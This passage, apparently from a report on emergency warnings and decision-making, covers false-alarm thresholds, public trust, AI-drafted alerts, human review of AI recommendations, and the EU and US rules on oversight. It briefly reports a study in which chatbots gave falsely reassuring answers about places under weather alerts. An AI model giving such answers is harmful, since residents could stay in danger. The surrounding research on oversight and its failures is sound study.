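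At a threshold of 20 per cent, 29 of the program's 45 recommendations to salt (64 per cent) proved unnecessary. At 10 per cent, 38 of 56 (68 per cent) were unnecessary. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the nine extra false alarms made the students less likely to follow the advice, an effect the researchers described as moderate.

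Raising the threshold from 20 to 40 per cent reduced false alarms to 53 per cent of recommendations, but the students followed the program less closely. The program missed 11 of the 18 frosts at 40 per cent, compared with two at 20 per cent. Reducing false alarms by raising the threshold leads to more missed emergencies, which may damage trust as much.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, had suggested raising the threshold on theoretical grounds. They changed the cost-loss rule to let some people ignore a warning. If q is the share who comply, a warning costs qC + (1 − q)pL on average. As long as q is constant, the best threshold is still C/L, because the cost and the benefit of warning shrink together. The answer changes if people comply less when warnings come too readily. In the simplest version, q equals the threshold itself and every forecast probability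 is equally common. With c standing for C/L, the best threshold is then

(2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)) / 3

This gives a warning threshold of 58 per cent for the levee county, compared with 6.7 per cent under the ordinary rule. Roulston and Smith pointed out that at the time the UK Met Office used a 60 per cent threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high unless the public is very intolerant of false alarms.

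The 58 per cent depends on an extreme assumption. In the model, if the county evacuated at a threshold of 6.7 per cent, only 6.7 per cent of residents would obey, which is much worse than anything in the tornado studies. Roulston and Smith also tried less extreme assumptions. For a cost-loss ratio of 1 per cent and people moderately intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold was about 30 per cent, and using it cut average costs by more than half. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant, the gain was below 5 per cent. Floods that threaten a levee are rare, so the county has little reason to make so large a change.

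### Adding trust to the threshold

The county can instead treat lost trust as one more cost of a false alarm. As an illustration, suppose an unnecessary evacuation lowers compliance in the next real flood by 2 percentage points. Two per cent of $60 million is $1.2 million, which raises the cost of the false alarm from $4 million to $5.2 million. The action threshold then rises from 6.7 per cent to 5.2 / (5.2 + 60 − 4), or about 8.5 per cent.

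A missed emergency can also reduce trust, perhaps more than a false alarm does. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares the 1976 evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean with the failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019. No eruption followed the evacuation, but later assessments considered it justified, while the failures to warn drew lasting criticism. If a missed flood lowers later compliance by 5 points, it costs the county a further $3 million, and the threshold falls back to about 8.1 per cent.

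| Compliance lost after a false alarm | Total cost of a false alarm | Threshold if a missed flood costs no trust | Threshold if a missed flood costs $3 million in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| 2 points | $5.2 million | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| 5 points | $7 million | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| 10 points | $10 million | 15.2% | 14.5% |

Lost trust changes the threshold more when it follows a false alarm than when it follows a missed flood. A missed flood already costs $60 million, so adding the cost of lost trust barely changes the threshold, whereas a false alarm costs much less to begin with.

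The 2-point figure may be too high for an evacuation. Trainor and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which false alarms did not significantly affect whether people evacuated or took other protective action in later disasters. Their own tornado interviews did find an effect, which allows a rough check on the figure. Suppose seven of a county's ten warnings in three years were false. One more false alarm would raise the false alarm ratio from 70 to about 73 per cent. If half the residents would otherwise have taken some action, Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that this share would fall by about 1.4 points. This assumes that false alarms caused the difference between counties, which the interviews cannot establish.

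The duty officer can make the 2:40 a.m. decision without knowing exactly how much a false alarm would reduce trust. With a 30 per cent forecast, ordering the evacuation is still cheaper unless a false alarm would lower compliance by more than 33 percentage points. Trust could change the decision when the forecast is around 7 or 10 per cent, but a smaller step, such as opening shelters and waking the care homes, would then cost less money and do less damage to trust.

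The charge for lost trust also can't be added again for every false alarm. At 2 points each, the 36 false alarms that the stream detector raised in ten years would have reduced compliance by 72 points. The loss must therefore level off, as it did among the drivers, or fade between events. If the next real flood is twenty years away, much of the lost trust may have returned by then, which would make the $1.2 million charge too high.

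### Warnings written or sent by AI

Trust also depends on who residents think a message comes from. In October 2026 Grist reported that an emergency manager in Alabama had published a chatbot-made graphic of the winds Hurricane Isaias might bring to the county. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, said the graphic was not meteorologically accurate. Residents who noticed the error would have had reason to doubt the county's next map, even if a meteorologist drew it.

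AI may write better alerts than a rushed official does. Grist gave Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, a real flood alert from a county in New Mexico. The alert told people to evacuate but did not identify the sender, the place where water was rising or the people who had to leave. Software from a company called EM1, trained on Sutton's research, rewrote it in seconds with the county's name, an order to move to higher ground and a warning not to drive through floodwater. The software left blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates, which an official would have to fill in before the alert could be used.

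About a hundred government agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but none uses it to automate alerts for extreme weather. Experts interviewed by Grist said that many emergency managers use chatbots unofficially, and that it is too early to tell how AI-generated content is affecting trust in government. Ginny Katz, whose consultancy advises disaster officials on technology, expects people to find such content inauthentic. Faster drafting could also lead agencies to send more alerts, and therefore more false alarms.

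The experimental evidence on AI as a source of warnings is indirect. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter? (2024)* tested labels that warned social media users about false posts and credited the warning to AI, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. All the labels reduced trust in the false posts. The AI label reduced it most, though only very slightly more than the platform's label. This suggests that people do not reject a warning just because it comes from a machine. The finding may not apply to evacuation orders, however, because following one can mean leaving home at night, while believing a label requires no action.

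Residents may also ask a chatbot whether an official warning is true, since most people look for confirmation before they move. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance (2026)* used real alerts from the National Weather Service to test whether a chatbot would wrongly reassure people. When the chatbot had no access to alert data, 26 of its 69 answers about places under an alert (38 per cent) were falsely reassuring. These answers described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, though none denied that an alert existed. A worried resident could easily take them as a reason to stay.

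Some evidence, again indirect, supports putting a known official's name on a warning. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were less common, regardless of the actual false alarm ratio. Ripberger and colleagues found that trust in the National Weather Service made people more likely to say they would act. A name also gives residents someone to question if the warning proves wrong. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that he would let a chatbot draft an alert but would want control over sending it. If he checks its location, time and instructions, he can truthfully sign it as his own.

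### Trust lost through conduct

Officials can lose the public's trust even when the forecast is right. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the "Stay At Home" campaign was effective at maximising compliance in the first lockdown, although its simplicity may have discouraged people from seeking medical help. Later rules were complex and varied by area and across the four nations, and people struggled to understand which ones applied. Governments also blurred the line between advice and law, which undermined trust and compliance and in some cases made enforcement practically impossible for the police.

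Allegations that ministers and advisers had broken the rules caused "huge distress" and undermined confidence in the governments, according to the Inquiry. Its summary does not estimate how many people stopped complying as a result. Even a modest fall in compliance could matter, since in the model of Italy's first wave a difference of about ten points could determine whether the virus was eliminated or hospitals overflowed. A leader who breaks the rules gives people a reason to think that the danger is exaggerated or the burden is unfair, and better forecasts can't remove either suspicion.

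Unclear instructions can have similar effects without any misconduct. Weeks after a large wildfire in 2017, heavy rain threatened Montecito, California, with mudslides. Grist reports that the county told people in a "voluntary evacuation zone" to be ready to leave, although most of them should have left immediately. Many took the notice as optional, and others did not want to evacuate twice in a month. The mudslide killed 23 people. A clearer order would have helped the people who thought they had a choice, but might not have persuaded those who did not want to evacuate again.

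### Repairing trust

Trust can take a long time to return. In a laboratory study published in 2012, Joslyn and LeClerc found that inaccurate forecasts kept lowering people's trust even after the forecasts improved. Agencies so have good reason to act within minutes of a false alarm.

An agency should cancel a false alert through the same channels that carried it. Trainor and colleagues note that the National Weather Service has no way to tell the public that a tornado warning was false, or why, so residents must work it out from the weather outside. In 2023, the earthquake app MyShake mistakenly woke users at 3:19 a.m. with a test alert they expected seven hours later. Graff reports that a spokesman blamed a mix-up over time zones, which was easy to understand.

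The explanation should fit the error. After a malfunction, people need to know what broke and when someone will fix it. The false earthquake alert in Nevada came mostly from faulty equipment, but the fuller account took almost six weeks. The agency could have published what it knew on the first day and marked what was still uncertain, as Mackie advises. After a justified evacuation, residents need to know how close the danger came. If the county tells them that the river stopped 20 centimetres below the top of the levee, more of them may see the night as a narrow escape.

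Stating the probability beforehand prepares people for warnings that prove unnecessary. In the road-salting game, students who saw the chance of frost beside the program's advice made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than students who saw only the advice (an average rating of 2.74 against 2.49 on a six-point scale). In an earlier version of the game, explaining the cost-loss rule to students improved neither their trust nor their decisions. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people who saw the probability of a tornado understood the risk better and trusted the warning more than people who saw only the outline of the warned area. Colour-coding the map led to several misunderstandings.

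A low probability can also persuade people not to evacuate. When the chance of frost was barely high enough to justify salting, students who saw both the probability and the advice chose not to salt the roads more than half the time. This supports Mileti and Sorensen's advice to keep probabilities out of urgent public warnings, especially in a county that evacuates at a probability of 8 per cent.

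The county can avoid the conflict by sending the two messages at different times. Before the flood season, it can tell residents that it will order them to leave while the chance of a flood is still small, that most of these orders will prove unnecessary, and why it accepts this. During the season, it can publish a daily danger level, as fire services do. On the night of an evacuation, the phone alert should name the sender, the streets to evacuate, the road to take and the deadline for leaving.

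## What human review adds and what the law requires

Almost all agencies that use AI in emergencies promise that a person will check its recommendations, and lawmakers increasingly require this. Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce, and in experiments they often don't.

### When a reviewer improves the decision

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and people using AI. People using AI did better than people alone, but worse, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as the duty officer must. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, combinations succeed at creating content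 and at tasks that people do better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and few involved emergencies. AI has since surpassed people at more tasks, so human reviewers may now lower accuracy more often.

Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the losses. Suppose a share e of the software's recommendations are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those and overturns a share f of the correct ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

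e × c > (1 − e) × f

If the software errs in 10 per cent of cases and the reviewer corrects half of the errors, review helps only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about 5.6 per cent of the correct recommendations. If an upgrade cuts the software's error rate to 2 per cent, the limit falls to about 1 per cent, and the same reviewer may then introduce more errors than they correct.

The cost of each error matters as well as the number of errors. In the levee county, an official who overrules a recommendation to stay put saves $56 million if the flood comes and wastes $4 million if it does not. One correct override offsets 14 mistaken ones, so a reviewer who looks for missed emergencies can reduce total losses even while lowering accuracy.

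Showing reviewers how confident the software is can help them, but more accurate confidence scores don't always help more. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user study in which the scores helped people whether or not they were accurate. In another, people did better when the scores were skewed towards too much or too little confidence. In a third, improving the AI made the team perform worse.

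Nalisnick and colleagues also proved that a rule cannot always give each case to whoever is better at it if the person has information that the software lacks, because the rule then cannot fully identify the cases where the person would do better. For example, a duty officer may have just driven past a blocked culvert. Nothing in the software's data would prompt a question about it, so the officer needs the power to step in without being asked.

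### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured it in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. All the students had gauges that worked perfectly, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, 59 per cent of the students using it responded correctly, compared with 97 per cent of those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed it anyway.

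Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80 to about 20 per cent. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

More time also helps people catch an AI's mistakes. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment by Rastogi and others that varied how long people had to consider an AI's prediction. People disagreed with 48 per cent of its wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25 seconds.

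An effect of that size would matter to the levee county. The earlier calculation found that review was worthwhile for up to 36 minutes if the software errs in 10 per cent of cases and the official in 4 per cent. It assumed that the software's recommendation does not influence the official. If the official instead corrects 48 per cent of the software's errors and overturns 4 per cent of its correct recommendations, together they err in 8.8 per cent of cases, and review is worthwhile for only about seven minutes. If the official corrects 67 per cent, they err in 6.9 per cent and the limit rises to about 19 minutes. The extra 15 seconds of thought would cost the county $25,000 and save it more than $1 million on average. The experiment did not involve emergencies, so these figures only illustrate how large the effect could be.

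Rastogi's group also gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. Combined with explanations, this reduced the bias further. An emergency agency should be wary of copying this approach, though, because reviewers would spend the least time on errors the AI made with high confidence.

Alarm fatigue is a different problem, in which people who receive too many alarms start to ignore them, including the correct ones. The best measurements come from medicine. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how primary care clinicians responded to reminders from their records software. Clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per patient visit. The likelihood fell by a further 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders they had seen before.

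The stream detector that raises 36 false alarms and nine correct ones in ten years goes off fewer than five times a year, which is unlikely to tire anyone. But a duty officer responsible for a dozen such streams would get about 54 alarms a year, four-fifths of them false.

An agency can measure both problems in its own staff. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto baggage scans and record how many the screeners catch. An emergency agency could similarly put wrong recommendations into its drills, along with gauge readings that contradict them, and count how many of the errors the duty officers notice.

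### Forecasters and automated storm guidance

Some of the most realistic experiments took place at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Oklahoma, where the US National Weather Service and its research partners test new tools. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (2018), by Karstens, Correia and colleagues, describes four annual rounds from 2014 to 2017, in which 30 forecasters issued forecasts for live storms and for past storms replayed as if live. From 2015, emergency managers used these forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound the sirens.

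Software outlined each storm on a map, updated the outline about every two minutes and estimated the chance of severe weather. Forecasters could share the work with the software in four ways.

| Level | Who draws and moves the storm's outline | Who sets the other parts, such as the probability and the written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2 | Forecaster | Software sets at least one of them |
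| 3 | Software | Forecaster sets at least one of them |
| 4 | Software | Software |

In 2015 the forecasters made about 60 per cent of their forecasts by hand, partly because the software marked far too many possible tornadoes, so they deleted its outlines and started again. In 2016, with revised tools, they used level 3 for more than 80 per cent of the forecasts that the software could help with, and level 3 remained the most common choice in 2017. They tended to leave weak storms to the software and take full control of the most dangerous ones.

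When the forecasters shared the work with the software, they changed its outline only 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and its speed or direction 40 to 50 per cent of the time. They usually rewrote the explanation and replaced the probabilities. Their use of the automated probabilities rose from about 5 per cent to 30 per cent in 2017, when the software began to predict how each storm's probability would change instead of assuming a steady decline.

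The software often lost track of storms that merged or split. At first, forecasters took over the storm's outline, and sometimes the whole forecast, which increased their workload. The researchers then changed the tool so that the forecaster's last outline stayed on the map, and emergency managers kept receiving information, until the forecaster decided what to do with the outline.

Karstens and colleagues recorded what forecasters did and how long it took, but not whether their changes made the forecasts more accurate. Two comparisons give some indication. In earlier tests, automated forecasts had more reliable probabilities and smaller false-alarm areas than human forecasts, but scored worse on other measures of accuracy. In a three-month comparison, automated forecasts caught reported severe weather about as often as official warnings did at the same lead time. This comparison included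 only forecasts near a report of severe weather, so it does not indicate how many false alarms the software would raise.

James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, studied the strain on forecasters in the 2016 round. A common cause was the number of storms one person had to keep up to date. With more storms, forecasters had less time to examine the radar and eventually lost track of the overall situation. According to *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (2025), forecasters have also used the automated probabilities in operations to follow storm trends and gain confidence in their decisions.

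### Software against people in a simulated disaster

In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (2025), Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues reported that their AI system was 38.93 per cent more accurate than people. In the five steps of each simulated scenario, the system or the participant judged whether a social media post was relevant to a disaster, what kind of help it concerned, and how much damage was visible in photographs, satellite images and drone images. The system was right 88 per cent of the time and the groups of people 61 to 66 per cent. The 38.93 per cent is a relative difference, and the absolute gap is about 25 percentage points.

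The 61 participants were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 stakeholders involved in rescue or relief. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts. The participants answered an online survey without help from AI, so the study compares software with people and does not test whether human review improves the software's advice.

The scoring also favoured the software, which had learned from the same labelled collections that supplied the test questions. The researchers had merged some labels in ways that few people would guess. A building with minor damage counted as "major damage" in a satellite image but as "no damage" in a drone image, so a careful participant could get both wrong. Some of the reported results also conflict. The system is reported to have scored a perfect 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, but its average could not then be 1.4, as reported.

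The wider research has a similar gap. Most results in Domfeh and Dancy's review measure how well software sorts messages or images, or how quickly it drafts a plan. They rarely show whether officials using it made better decisions. Domfeh and Dancy call for rigorous tests in real conditions and want human judgement to remain central.

These tests may also put too much weight on accuracy. In one exercise, practitioners in Florida accepted information that was only 50 per cent accurate, as long as it arrived within a day. That standard makes sense for decisions they can correct later. For example, search crews sent out using a rough damage map can move on if they find nothing. The same standard would be a poor one for an evacuation at night.

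### Language models as epidemic policymakers

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) prompted GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to act as the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week of a simulated year, the model received the latest case count and chose how much to restrict businesses, from 0 to 100 per cent.

The model tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell, so it was always reacting. Its previous decision was the best predictor of its next one. It chose milder restrictions when the past weeks it recalled had more cases, possibly because high numbers had come to look normal.

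The researchers then added a paragraph to the prompt explaining in plain language how infections cause more infections and how restrictions slow them. This cut the year's cases by about a third. They also averaged the decisions of ten copies of the model. Averaging without the paragraph increased infections by about a third in the version where only restrictions changed people's behaviour, while averaging with it cut cases by about half. An agency that runs a model ten times as a safeguard could therefore get a worse policy if the model misunderstands the problem.

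The simulated mayor had a much easier job than a real one. Its case counts were accurate and arrived at once, whereas a real government's counts may reflect infections from two weeks ago. The researchers did not measure the economic cost of the restrictions. They also told the model to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions, a value judgement that probably affected when it acted. They concluded that a language model's unaided output may not be good enough for high-stakes decisions.

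In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) gave language models more support, using a separate program to predict how an epidemic would develop under each policy, fixed rules from public health protocols to define which measures are acceptable, and stored lessons from earlier simulations. In a replay of the Omicron wave in the United States, the system's policies cut hospital admissions over eight weeks by 59 per cent compared with the policies that states actually used. In simulated epidemics of COVID-19 and influenza, the cuts were 22 and 33 per cent respectively.

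These results all come from simulations, and nobody can rerun the Omicron wave to check them. The researchers repeated the COVID-19 test in an independent simulator, and the system still beat the other methods. A fixed rule that matched the measures to the severity of the epidemic achieved 59 per cent of the basic language model's reduction with equally strict measures, so a government could get much of the benefit from a simple trigger that anyone can understand.

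Memon and colleagues also compared 2,640 of the system's decisions with the protocols, and 59 per cent stayed within them. Another 39 per cent kept masks and testing in place longer than the protocols required, which did little harm. The remaining 2 per cent, about 50 decisions, were unsafe. The system passes such decisions to a person.

The researchers want experts to approve the recommendations and officials to make the final decisions. They point out that the simulations leave out politics, uneven data and people's fatigue with restrictions. The system's forecasts were also overconfident, since ranges that should have contained 95 per cent of outcomes contained only about 68 per cent. Lessons can also mislead when conditions change. When the researchers applied lessons from Omicron to a first wave, in a population without immunity, the results were 12 per cent worse.

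Checking only the 2 per cent that break the protocols would not be enough, because a policy can follow every protocol and still depend on a bad forecast. When the researchers ran five versions of the forecasting program, the versions disagreed most when the forecasts turned out to be least accurate, so the system could also pass cases with high disagreement to a person.

### What a good handover contains

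A duty officer who receives a decision at 2:40 a.m. needs a message that has enough information to judge it and takes less than a minute to read. The table shows an example for the levee county, with some invented details.

| Item | What the duty officer reads |
|---|---|
| Probability and its basis | 30 per cent chance that the levee overflows before dawn, because more rain fell upstream than forecast |
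| Deadline | Decide by 3:00, or the road out will flood before everyone has left |
| Cost of delay | Waiting an hour for the next forecast loses about $9 million on average |
| Options, and whether they can be reversed | Evacuate everyone ($4 million, hard to reverse). Open shelters and send buses ($0.5 million, easy to reverse). Do nothing |
| What would change the advice | The upstream gauge starts to fall before 3:00 |
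| Default | If nobody answers by 2:50, the buses leave and residents get a message to move upstairs or uphill |

The best evidence on what recipients need comes from the storm experiments. In 2017 Karstens and colleagues asked six emergency managers to rate each part of a forecast from 1 to 10. All six gave the forecaster's written explanation a 10. The storm's arrival time came second, and some managers acted on it instead of waiting for the official warning. The forecaster's confidence came third, and the numerical probability ranked fifth for one type of storm and sixth for the other. The sample is tiny, but the ratings suggest that a probability is not much use without an explanation of its basis. The number still helps, since students in the road-salting game made better decisions when they saw it beside the advice.

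An explanation and a probability are not enough without a recommendation. In 2015 the emergency managers received only probabilities. Their written plans depended on official warnings, so they tried to work out when a warning would have applied. The researchers brought warnings back the next year.

The officer's deadline should be the latest time to decide, which is earlier than when the water arrives. Experienced managers could work this out because they knew how long their plans would take. A tired officer might make a mistake subtracting that time from the arrival time, and software can do it instantly.

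No comparable experiment has tested whether officials decide better when they see the losses from delay or how easily each option can be reversed. The case for including this information rests on the earlier calculations for waiting and acting in stages, in which the choice with the smallest loss depended on both.

The storm experiments offer some support for including changes to the advice in a handover. Emergency managers could read each storm's earlier explanations in order, which helped them act quickly, often before a warning. Forecasters also used their own notes when they returned to a storm after dealing with others. A handover from the duty officer to the director should therefore include the earlier messages. The argument for stating the default comes mainly from disasters such as the one in Kerr County, where the dispatcher's request to a supervisor had no time limit.

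### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest operating rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, sets the order in which they go out, or triages emergency patients. It also includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not name flood forecasting, wildfire detection or public warnings, so software that recommends evacuating 4,000 people could escape rules that apply to software that ranks emergency calls.

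Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, ignore or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to stay aware of. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

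The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. The oversight must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, so an agency could probably justify either approval or a veto window. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. An agency could give its staff the right training and a stop button and still have reviewers who accept nearly everything the system proposes.

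These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date would normally apply to emergency call software.

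The amended text, which EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, generally exempts systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A city that installs dispatch software in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years before the oversight rules apply.

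The July regulation also narrowed the term "safety component" to software whose intended purpose, as the supplier defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not count, so a supplier's description of its product can affect whether the rules apply. The regulation also softened the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now have to take measures to support staff in learning about it.

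### US rules for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum defines an AI use as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The office presumes that AI used in safety-critical functions of dams, emergency services and fire safety systems, among others, is high-impact.

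Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, and ensure human oversight and accountability. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

The rules for fail-safes matter most when nobody responds to an escalation. But for a levee, they do not settle whether the system should then act or do nothing, so the agency has to choose.

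The memorandum binds federal agencies but not the counties and cities that order most evacuations. A county that buys flood software might follow the same rules voluntarily, but many emergency agencies have at most one full-time employee to do the work. Outsiders can't easily check whether federal agencies comply. The agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but an entry can leave out how the agency limits the risks, as the Energy Department's did.

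### How an outbreak reaches the WHO's Director-General

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a formal chain for escalating outbreaks, which the International Health Regulations set out. It starts with a short list of questions for national officials:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

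A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event. If the answer to any two of the assessment questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox and a new subtype of human influenza, require notification in every case.

The Director-General then consults the country and an emergency committee of outside experts. The committee advises, but the Director-General alone decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern. Amended rules in force since September 2025 add a higher level, the pandemic emergency. The Director-General can issue temporary recommendations to countries, but these are not legally binding.

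The chain separates reporting from deciding. Two yes answers are enough for local officials to send a case upwards. Requiring them to judge whether the world faces an emergency would invite delay. The threshold for notification can be low because an unnecessary notification does little harm. A declaration needs more judgement because it can disrupt trade and travel.

The chain has deadlines for reporting, but no deadline forces a declaration if the experts disagree. The committee split over COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the declaration did not come until 30 January. The Director-General alone makes the final decision, so a divided committee cannot block it. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members were against it and six in favour.

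### Does the reviewer only absorb the blame?

Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human oversight can protect the technology at the expense of the person overseeing it. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where investigators faulted the operators although a light on the control panel had misled them into thinking a valve was closed.

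A duty officer could easily end up in the same position. The supplier has chosen the threshold, the software makes the recommendation, and the officer has a few minutes to accept or reject it. If the town floods, the record will show that the officer approved the decision to stay. Dcruz and colleagues argue that the unpredictability of machine learning makes it unreasonable to hold either operators or manufacturers fully accountable for its errors.

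Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. These requirements can make matters worse, because they give agencies a reason to adopt flawed software.

One reply is that removing the reviewer would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to answer for a wrong evacuation and nobody could stop one in progress. This is a good reason to keep the power to intervene, but it does not justify blaming the person who holds it for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

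A better reply is to make the institution responsible and test whether the reviewer has real control. Green proposes that an agency should have to show that oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. For an emergency agency, this would mean checking in drills that officers have enough time, can see evidence other than the software's recommendation, and overturn wrong recommendations planted in the exercise. If officers cannot catch the planted errors, the agency should change how the software hands decisions to them, automate the decision openly or stop using the software. The Dutch operators of the Maeslant barrier chose to automate openly. No one on shift has to approve a closure, and the operators are accountable for how often the barrier fails to close.

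Legal liability does not always depend on who had practical control. In the Valencia case, the Spanish courts have asked who had a legal duty to prevent the harm, so officials with the formal power to act could be liable even if the software left them little time to act. To reduce that risk, the levee county could state in writing that its duty officer is responsible for reading the handover and responding by the deadline, and that the county is responsible for the threshold, the default action and the choice of software.
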